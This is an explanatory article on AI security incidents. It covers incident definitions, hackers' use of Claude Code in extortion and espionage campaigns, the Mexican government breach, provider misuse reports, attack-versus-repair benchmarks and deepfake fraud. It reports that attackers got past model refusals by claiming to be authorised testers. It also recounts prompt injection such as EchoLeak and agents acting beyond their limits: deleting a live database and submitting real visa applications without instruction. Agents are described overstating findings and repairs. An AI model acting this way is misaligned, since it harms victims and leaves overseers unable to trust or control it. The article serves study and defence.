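# AI security incidents: misuse of generative AI, uncontrolled agents and flaws in open-source AI software

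## What counts as an AI security incident

An AI security incident is a breach of security that affected a real party and in which an AI system was the tool, the actor or the target. Examples include a fraudster cloning a voice to obtain a payment, an office assistant program forwarding private mail to a stranger, and an intruder breaking into the server on which a company runs its models. Fraud, accidental damage and intrusion are all older than AI, and much of the vocabulary for these incidents comes from ordinary computer security. The rest comes from efforts by governments and researchers since about 2022 to agree on when harm involving an AI system counts as an "incident".

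### Models, agents and the software around them

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of existing material, using a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output resembles that material. Most developers then train the model further to follow instructions but refuse some, such as requests for help with a crime. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude began as generative models behind a text box. On its own, such a model can only produce output, so if it writes a convincing fake letter from a bank, a person still has to send it.

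An AI agent is a generative model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox, so that it can act as well as answer. A user sets a goal. A surrounding program passes the goal to the model with a list of the available tools, and the model returns a request to use one of them, say to open a file. The program opens the file, adds the contents to the text that the model processes next, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide from the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and infrastructure security, describes the same two parts, a model and the "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. (The guide has "super intelligence", or SI, where most writers have AI. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and by November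 its own bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), had relabelled the event.)

An AI agent works with whatever permissions its operator gave it, so an agent with an administrator's login can do whatever an administrator can. The model also receives the user's instructions in the same stream of text as the emails and web pages the agent opens. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

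Open-source AI software is ordinary software with publicly available code, used to build models (such as PyTorch), serve them, meaning run them on a machine that answers requests over a network (such as vLLM), or connect them to tools and data (such as LangChain). People often confuse it with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A flaw in serving software exposes the server whichever model runs on it. Open-weight models may worry the police even when the software running them has no flaws, because the developer cannot close a criminal's account or take the model back.

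### From a flaw to a harm

A vulnerability is a flaw that breaks a system's security, such as a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. An exploit is a way of using the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that someone used before the software's maintainers knew of it, which left them zero days to repair it. Once a flaw is known, it usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

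Most entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more is "critical". The basic score combines how easily an attacker could use the flaw with how much damage a successful attack would do to the affected system. It doesn't account for how many organisations run the software or whether anyone has attacked them.

A CVE can be rated critical even if the flaw has harmed no one. The flaw exists, perhaps for years, before somebody finds and publishes it. Attackers can reach it on a particular machine only if they can send data to the faulty part, so a server on a closed internal network can have the flaw but be out of their reach. Harm occurs only if somebody exploits the flaw and this causes a loss, such as stolen records, a stopped service or a bill for computing time. With a zero-day, the exploitation comes before the publication. Suppose that 10,000 organisations run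 a program with a critical flaw, 600 of them have left it reachable from the internet, intruders get into 40, and 12 of those lose anything. The catalogue would hold one entry, and a headline could truthfully use any of the four figures, but only the 12 is a count of harm.

### Incidents, hazards and breaches of security

The usual starting point for AI is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could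 plausibly lead" to such harm, which includes near misses. Perset and Aranda also define two more severe categories than the ordinary incident. These are the serious incident, such as one that kills someone, and the disaster, which may test or exceed a community's capacity to cope.

The OECD's definitions are deliberately broad. They count deliberate misuse of an AI system as use. They treat psychological harm as harm to health, hate speech and disinformation as harm to rights, and an organisation's loss of money or reputation as harm to property. The OECD's tracker applies these definitions to news reports, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and includes every event that fits them, whether or not it involves security.

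Many AI incidents are not security incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, includes the example of the chatbot Grok, which produced antisemitic text and praise of Hitler in July 2025, soon after its maker, xAI, relaxed its safety filters. This was an AI incident by the OECD's definition, but nobody bypassed any protection. The same is true when a bank's model turns down creditworthy applicants from one part of town, which may be illegal but doesn't involve a security breach.

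US law, in a definition that NIST, NSA and CISA quote, describes a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. For example, someone reads or alters what they should not, or stops the system from working. The law also covers violations of security policies. It is looser than the OECD's definition of an incident because it includes events that only "imminently" threaten such damage. An AI security incident, in the sense used at the start, must involve a breach, as in the cybersecurity definition, and the breach must have affected a real party, as the OECD's definition requires.

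Fraud is harder to classify. Stanford HAI also describes scammers who used deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate a real person, to convince fans of the Chinese actor Jin Dong that they were talking to him. Some of the fans, mostly older women, sent money, but no computer was broken into. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST computer scientist, lists "deceiver" among the roles AI can play in an incident but puts it outside the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. There is still a good reason to count such cases, one that doesn't apply to offensive chatbot replies: a familiar face or voice works as an identity check, and a convincing imitation defeats that check much as a stolen password defeats a login.

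### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

Much of the public record consists of researchers showing what an attacker could do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, therefore separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone has only shown that the harm is possible. It illustrates the difference with two events from the summer of 2025. A coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. The deletion counts as realised harm because it destroyed real data. In the other event, EchoLeak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking anything in the message. EchoLeak counts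 as demonstrated capability because nobody documented a customer who lost data, even though the product was live and widely used.

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, found realised harm in 184 of their 487 records, or 38%. That share depends almost entirely on how the events came to light. Harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that began as researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, and in 179 of the 202 that began as attacks seen in the wild or as failures with no attacker. If researchers disclosed more flaws, the 38% would fall even if agents were no safer, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents do harm.

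Knowing whether researchers or attackers were involved is not enough to classify an event. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part, and Kumar and colleagues count that as realised harm. Of the 110 attacks and attempts in the wild, 18 had no documented victim. In the OECD's terms, a demonstrated capability is a hazard, and so is a database exposed on the internet, even if no researcher or thief has found it yet.

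### Tool, actor and target

An AI system can be the tool, the actor or the target in a breach, and these roles correspond to the three channels through which most cases reach the public. It is a tool when a person uses its output to do harm, which is the misuse of generative models. It is an actor when it takes the harmful step itself, either because an attacker has hijacked it or with no attacker involved, which is harm by agents. It is a target when an attacker breaks into, steals or corrupts it, often through a flaw or deliberately planted code in the open-source software it runs on.

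*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories: incidents in which AI is attacked, and incidents in which its misuse or malfunction causes harm. At the same workshop, Sean McGregor, whose 2021 paper introduced the AI Incident Database, presented three: accidents, security incidents in which the AI system is the target, and misuse. The three-way split seems more useful because misuse and malfunction need very different remedies. A state's hacking campaign calls for catching and blocking people, while an agent's blunder calls for better testing and tighter permissions.

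A hijacked agent does not fit neatly into any of these schemes, because it is both the target of the attack and the actor in the harm. Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection among attacks on AI. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A hijacked agent follows an adversary's instructions, so the agencies do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. It makes sense to group hijacked agents with other agents, because the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do, but to keep them separate within that group, because only a hijacking has an attacker whom someone could stop.

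A control incident is not always a security incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Nobody had told it to, which is what the agencies mean by "uninstructed". But the department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. On a strict reading there was no breach, so the case falls just short of a security incident. Others may define the term differently, and the official terms are not yet settled. NIST (2026) has a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and agents open for comment until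 18 December.

### A test in three questions

Most cases can be sorted by three questions. The first is whether a person intended the harm. The second is whether the AI acted by itself, meaning that it took the consequential step without a person choosing that step at the time. The third is which component failed: the model, its permissions, the software, the software's settings, or a human procedure.

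The following four cases are invented. In the first, a fraudster clones a managing director's voice from a conference video and uses it to call an accounts clerk, who transfers €40,000. In the second, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and the assistant follows hidden instructions in one message and forwards a contract to an outside address. In the third, a programmer asks an agent to clear out some test data, and the agent deletes the live customer database. In the fourth, a clinic installs an open-source program for serving a model and leaves it open to the internet without a password, and a stranger copies the patient notes that staff had typed into it.

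| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the AI act by itself? | What failed | Role and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Yes, the caller | No | The company's check on payments | Tool; misuse |
| Hidden instruction | Yes, the sender | Yes | The model, and its permission to send mail unasked | Actor, and also target; agents (hijacked) |
| Deleted database | No | Yes | The model, and its access to live data | Actor; agents (no attacker) |
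| Open server | Yes, the intruder | No | The server's settings | Target; open-source software |

In the cloned-voice case, the AI system worked as designed, and the fix, such as calling the director back on a known number, does not involve AI.

The forwarded contract and the deleted database can look alike to the affected company, because in both cases an agent with a valid login did something that nobody there wanted. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read beforehand. Without one, the investigator may well mistake a hijacking for a malfunction.

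The clinic's server was a hazard, and it became an incident when the stranger connected. The incident may have no CVE, since the program could be working exactly as its manual describes. If the program ships with no password set, the clinic and the maintainers will blame each other, and there is no agreed way to decide who is responsible.

Some cases belong to two channels. A criminal might use a chatbot to help write an exploit for a known flaw in an open-source model server, break into a company that hasn't installed the fix, and steal its customers' conversations. AI is then both the tool and the target. McGregor argues that it is also a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve, so if the criminal got past the chatbot's refusals, they also breached a safeguard at the company that runs it. If they had used an open-weight model with no such safeguard,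 the same theft would have involved one fewer breach.

Anyone counting incidents has to put those that involve both misuse and a software flaw in one category or count them twice. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 50 involve only misuse, 35 only software flaws, and 15 both. Assigning the mixed cases to misuse gives 65 misuse incidents and 35 software incidents, while assigning them to software gives 50 of each. Counting them in both categories gives 65 and 50, which adds up to 115 instead of 100. Kumar and colleagues use both approaches. Each record in their registry has exactly one causal role but can have several codes for how the harm came about, and 451 records have 964 of these codes. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) list six ways an AI system can be connected with an incident, from direct cause to intentional misuse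 and human error, and invite the person filing the report to select all that apply.

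## Generative AI in the hands of hackers

People broke into computer networks long before generative AI existed, and intrusions still follow roughly the same stages. An intruder first gathers information about possible targets (reconnaissance) and prepares tools, including malware (harmful software). The intruder then gains initial access, often through a stolen password, an unpatched software flaw or a phishing message that tricks an employee. Once inside, the intruder collects more passwords and uses them to reach other machines (lateral movement). In the last stage, the intruder may copy data out (exfiltration), shut systems down or demand money.

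### Where models help

During 2025, hackers went from using generative AI in the early stages of an attack to using it in nearly all of them. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, recalls that in March attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot as they tried to build malware and phishing lures. After Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, they used it to produce attack scripts faster. By September, one group was using an agent to do most of the technical work of an intrusion.

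Most misusers had not gone so far and wanted help preparing attacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's use of Claude according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. Of these accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in.

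Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the type of attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse and counted users rather than victims, so their figures don't measure how many intrusions AI made possible.

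### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the first widely reported case of an agent used throughout a criminal intrusion. In about a month, a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped during live break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It then analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

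The human operator decided to run an extortion business and gave Claude standing instructions, which included preferred methods and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Claude made many of the choices within those instructions, such as which data to take. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and export-controlled documents from a defence contractor. The operator threatened to publish it, whereas criminals who extort companies usually encrypt the victim's files and sell back the key. It is unclear whether the extortion succeeded, because Anthropic lists the sums demanded but no payments.

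### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although CyberScoop's article opens with the claim that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

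The group built a program that connected Claude Code to freely available tools for testing network security and gave Claude one task after another. Once a person entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the copied data by its intelligence value. People decided whether to move from looking to breaking in, whether to use the stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Like the extortionist, these operators posed as security professionals.

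Claude often exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work and people did the rest, a figure that made headlines. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. If the estimate is right, each hour of human work accomplished five to ten times as much as it would have without AI. That fits Klein's remark to CyberScoop that such a campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. But the estimate leaves out the work people did to build the connecting program, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. Because it is based on request volume, it also counts AI activity that produced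 nothing useful.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers that other organisations can look for in their own records. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* noted that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in.

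Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but had chosen not to release them to the public. This helps those organisations, but readers still have to take Anthropic's word for the 80 to 90% figure. The company later became more open, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for several other groups.

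The attribution to China is also hard to test. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, a target list that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose a closely watched American model when it could use a private one. She suggested the group wanted to be noticed, though she had no direct evidence.

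### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Outsiders had more to examine in the next large case, because the attacker's conversations with Claude were lying in a publicly accessible place. Gambit Security, an Israeli security vendor, found them while looking for traces of recent attacks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) gives the vendor's account. An unknown attacker, active for about a month from December 2025, broke into Mexico's tax authority, its electoral institute, four state governments and other bodies. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. (Mexico has about 130 million people, so this can't be a count of living taxpayers.)

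According to Gambit, Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote scripts to exploit them and executed thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit found evidence that the attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Claude objected early on that an honest tester has no reason to hide what they did, but the attacker kept pressing until it cooperated. Claude continued to refuse some requests even after the attacker got past its safeguards. When Claude got stuck, the attacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

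A second vendor, the industrial security specialist Dragos, examined more than 350 files from the attack on Monterrey's water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line program, written entirely by Claude, for exploring the network after entry and stealing from it. While mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked it to the industrial control systems. The attacker had shown no knowledge of such systems, but Claude identified the server as important and tried many likely passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

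Parts of the story are in dispute. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's improper requests, whereas Dragos found that they had processed collected data and produced structured output in Spanish. Both statements could be true if the models refused some requests and answered others. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. But Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the attacker had bypassed Claude's safeguards and banned the accounts. The evidence that AI did much of the technical work is therefore fairly strong, although the figures of 150 gigabytes and 195 million records come only from Gambit.

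### The providers' reports in 2026

By 2026 several AI companies were publishing regular reports on misuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of models. It draws on Google's Gemini model and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) stresses that attackers combine AI with older tools and sometimes use different models for different steps, as the Mexican attacker did. Most of the case studies in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), cover scams or covert influence campaigns.

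Anthropic's September report has the most detail on intrusions. It covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the company warns that it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The table lists the five main hacking groups, with Anthropic's figures.

| Group | Who they were | Whom they targeted | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, apparently the state-linked group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
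| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Companies and, through them, their customers | In one breach of a software provider, data belonging to about 200 client organisations |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal operation | Hotel booking and finance platforms, then about 30 AI companies in four days | 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI vendor's access keys; no access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
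| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies | Internal access to at least 14 |

Outside evidence supports at least one part of this. The Russian group intercepted guests' traffic on hotel Wi-Fi to infect their devices, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026.

The amount of human work varied between operations. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In other operations, a person chose each target and Claude ran the commands. In all of these operations, people decided whom to attack and how to make money from the results, unlike in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which no criminal directed. More autonomy did not reliably lead to more damage. According to Anthropic, a human directed every step in several of the most serious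 compromises.

### How attackers get their models

An attacker can use a commercial model, run an open-weight model on their own machines, or pay for a service built for criminals. According to the security vendor Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), most attackers would rather bypass the safeguards of a mainstream commercial model than host a model themselves. Commercial models appeal to them because they need no expensive hardware and come with good agent software. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code. However, the provider can refuse requests, close the account and tell the police.

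Some attackers shift this risk to someone else by stealing an API key, the secret code that lets a customer's software use a paid model. The activity then appears under the victim's name, the victim is billed for the computing, and the key can be resold. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic also describes fraud within the trade in stolen access, by a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins.

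When hackers host an open-weight model themselves, no provider can refuse their requests or report them. AI companies' reports will therefore miss almost all of this misuse, and its absence from them is weak evidence that it isn't happening. Weak performance may no longer do much to deter hackers from using these models. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had agents try to exploit flaws that were not public, and scored them from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from Chinese model families released with open weights, scored 0.59 and 0.52. If results like these hold up outside the test, Check Point's ranking may not last.

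Criminal services mostly sell convenience. Check Point Research reports that phishing kits now include a language model whose safeguards the seller has already bypassed, and that other services supply AI voices for fraudulent phone calls. Buyers don't need hardware or the skill to get around a model's refusals. The model in such a kit may be the same one that other attackers use through an ordinary account.

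### Faster attacks or new ones

Many defenders think AI speeds up known attacks without creating new kinds. Dragos reached this conclusion after studying the Mexican files, and Anthropic wrote in September that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. Recent cases support some parts of this view better than others.

There is good evidence that the techniques are familiar. The intruders used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched flaws, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Guru and colleagues also matched all 13,873 actions they observed to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. This result is weaker than it looks because they were sorting the actions into a list of known techniques. They note that the catalogue has no entry for an agent that chains many steps together and chooses the next one by itself. GTG-1002 received the maximum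 risk score, although its 30 catalogued techniques made it resemble dozens of medium-risk accounts.

Attackers no longer use AI only on flaws that somebody else has found. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source administration tool, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own errors probably hindered the attack, while Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented it. GTG-10007 had agents searching network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible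 zero-days in a month. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. These flaws were new but of familiar kinds, and legitimate researchers are also using AI to find flaws.

Besides saving attackers time, generative AI lets some of them do things they couldn't have done without it, even slowly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who sold AI-built ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a package. The seller apparently couldn't write or repair its core parts without Claude. The attacker at the Monterrey utility had no evident knowledge of industrial systems until the model supplied it.

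How much AI speeds up attacks is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that one intruder used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Dragos estimates that AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Nobody has timed the same attackers doing the same job without AI, so Easterly's objection to the GTG-1002 report applies to these cases too.

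Familiar defences still work against these familiar attacks. At the water utility, a password screen kept the attacker out of the control systems. However, the Russian group had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security products began to recognise it, so a defence that relies on recognising known malware now works for less time. Dragos advises organisations to keep the basic protections and also watch their networks for intruders who get past them. The closest thing to a new kind of attack targets AI systems themselves. GTG-50020 got its first AI keys through prompt injection against a vendor's automated test system.

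### Attack against repair

Faster attacks would matter less if defenders sped up as much. Heldt and colleagues tested this in October 2026, using five software environments that were not public. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, including real ones that they had reported privately and that were still unrepaired. The fifth was their own variant of a communication protocol. No description or fix for these flaws had been published, so a model was much less likely to have seen the answer in training. Seven agents had up to three hours per task, either to exploit a flaw or to repair it without breaking the program. Automated tests scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

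Agents scored higher on repair than on attack in two of the five environments, by 0.50 to 0.33 and by 0.38 to 0.32. They scored higher on attack in the other three, and in two of those every agent scored zero on repair. The choice of model affected the scores as much as the software did. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. In a separate set of tasks about flaws in cryptography, agents did better on repair.

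The researchers also tried three older systems on 209 publicly disclosed memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, 175 against 161, but that difference could be due to chance. It exploited 40 fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repaired three fewer, so it was worse at attacking rather than better at defending.

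In a repeated contest, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then tried to break it again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as an attacker's win if the repair broke the program or didn't build, so the score doesn't measure how often an attacker defeats a working repair. The attacker could read the new code and, when one was available, start from the original exploit. Both sides carried on from earlier rounds, so the results are not independent, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for these contests, had been the better repairer when it did each job separately, so the rules of the contest probably account for much of the lopsided score.

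Those rules reflect a real imbalance, though, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a repair has to close them all and leave the software working. A separate analysis covered 524 test intervals in which a defender had stopped the original exploit. Another exploit still worked in 92 of them, or 18%.

The results don't show that AI agents favor attackers or defenders in general. Heldt and colleagues chose software that they knew well, so the five environments are not a representative sample. Points for attack and points for repair are also not equivalent. The tests measured agents working alone, whereas real defenders can check an agent's work and have other protections if a program is faulty, but need time to install a fix. Checking matters a good deal at present because, in the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, and 9 of those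 repairs did not get full marks.

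## Fraud and impersonation with generated text, voices and video

Fraudsters don't need to break into a network if they can persuade someone to hand over money. They usually do this by impersonating someone, such as the victim's grandson, a chief executive or a famous actor. Generative AI can make these impersonations more convincing, and it makes them cheaper to tailor to each victim.

### Why a familiar voice proves less

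People often identify each other by voice, face, identity documents or writing style, all of which used to be hard to copy. Voice-cloning software can now produce new speech in a person's voice from a recording, such as a conference video or a social media post, and the victim can't change their voice as they would a stolen password. Image and video models can do much the same for faces and documents. A language model can imitate a person's writing from a few old messages, and it can write phishing emails without the clumsy grammar that used to give many of them away.

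Fraudsters can use AI to fake a place as well as a person. The OECD's *AI-Generated Police Video Used in Major Fraud, Victim Loses NT$89 Million* (2025), which summarises news reports, describes a Taiwanese case in which scammers posing as police showed the victim an AI-generated police station on a video call. She lost NT$89 million (about US$3 million).

Generative AI can make tailored fraud profitable by lowering the cost of each approach. Suppose a fraudster needs two hours to research one person and write a believable approach, and values that time at $10 an hour. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $5,000, each approach earns $5 on average but costs $20, so the fraudster does better by sending one crude message to everybody. If a model cuts the cost to 50 cents, each tailored approach makes an average profit of $4.50, even if it is no more persuasive than before. People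 with modest savings then become worth targeting. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers using AI this way, to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

### From recordings to live conversation

A recorded fake is the easiest to make well, because the fraudster can throw away bad attempts, but it can't answer questions. In May 2026 Singapore's police published footage of a Zoom call in which the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and other officials seemed to take part. According to ASEAN TechSec's *Singapore Police detail deepfake Zoom scam impersonating senior government officials*, the police said that the call was fabricated and that deepfake technology had altered parts of it. That sounds more like prepared footage than a face changed live, though the description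 doesn't rule out a live change.

In a live fake, software alters the speaker's voice or face during the call, so the impostor can respond. According to the OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Used in Major Romance Scam in Taipei* (2026), members of a gang in Taipei met men through dating sites and used voice-changing software to sound like women on the phone.

Live video has also appeared in alleged crimes, but the evidence is weaker. The US Department of Justice accuses senior staff of a telecommunications company of collecting a departed employee's salary for almost five years. When the personnel department asked for an exit interview by video, the defendants allegedly had an impostor use an AI program to take on the former employee's face. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists new entries in the AI Incident Database, includes a reported attempt to impersonate the head of Veriff, a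 company that sells identity checks, using real-time deepfake video on WhatsApp.

Cloned websites imitate a company instead of a person. Atherton lists an allegation by Google that a group called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to build phishing sites for text-message scams. Google runs Gemini, so it is in an unusually good position to know how the group used it. For most fake shops, nobody has comparable evidence of AI use, and ordinary software can also copy a web page.

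Automated conversation is the hardest to confirm, because a victim sees only the messages. The FBI says romance scammers use chatbots to write profiles and scripts. Atherton's list includes two "purportedly AI-powered" platforms for scammers, one reportedly used in a forced-labour operation in Myanmar and the other linked to $75 million in proceeds. Neither entry shows that a model ran a scam from first message to payment without human involvement.

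In a January 2025 case, Hong Kong police made 31 arrests in an operation against a syndicate that used deepfake pictures of attractive women to lure victims from other countries. The syndicate still relied on people to do much of the talking, and it had to train them. *How Hong Kong deepfake scam group taught recruits to pass as rich* (South China Morning Post, 2025) describes notebooks police seized, which coached recruits to chat about golf, learning Japanese and very expensive red wine.

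All four kinds of fake have been used outside the laboratory, although the proof of AI use varies widely. A criminal conviction is among the better kinds of proof. China Daily (2026) reports that a man named Wu made a phone call in front of an elderly woman so that she would hear what seemed to be her grandson's voice but was a clone. She lost 20,000 yuan, and two other victims' losses brought the total to 60,000 yuan (over $8,000). In November 2025 a court sentenced Wu to two years and one month in prison.

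### The many false Jin Dongs

Deepfakes of the Chinese actor Jin Dong, which cheated some of his older fans, became widely known in March 2025, when he spoke about them publicly. Stanford HAI describes a woman who nearly divorced her husband and planned to cross the country to meet the man she thought was Jin. According to the AI Incident Database, the scammers reportedly also cloned his voice. Its entry is based on a single report of Jin's warning and lists the tools' developers as unknown.

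Fake accounts were impersonating Jin well before the 2025 case. Around 2020, a 61-year-old woman in Jiangxi province was ready to leave her family because she had become convinced that he loved her. Shen and Qu report in *Older women on China's TikTok are being scammed by flirtatious fake celebrities* that she had spent months watching videos from an account that wasn't his, believing that he was sending them to her. Her case closely resembles the 2025 one, and Shen and Qu attribute the deception to fake accounts, which anyone could make by hand.

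A later group made money from the same trick. Xu (2023), in *Eight women prosecuted for impersonating actor Jin Dong*, reports that a ring in Shanghai took more than 300,000 yuan ($41,200) from his fans between May 2022 and June 2023, partly by inviting them into fake fan groups. Split equally, that is around 3,000 yuan a month for each member. Xu does not mention AI, but automation could expand a scam that earns so little for the work involved, because a model that handled most of the chatting would let the same eight people target far more fans.

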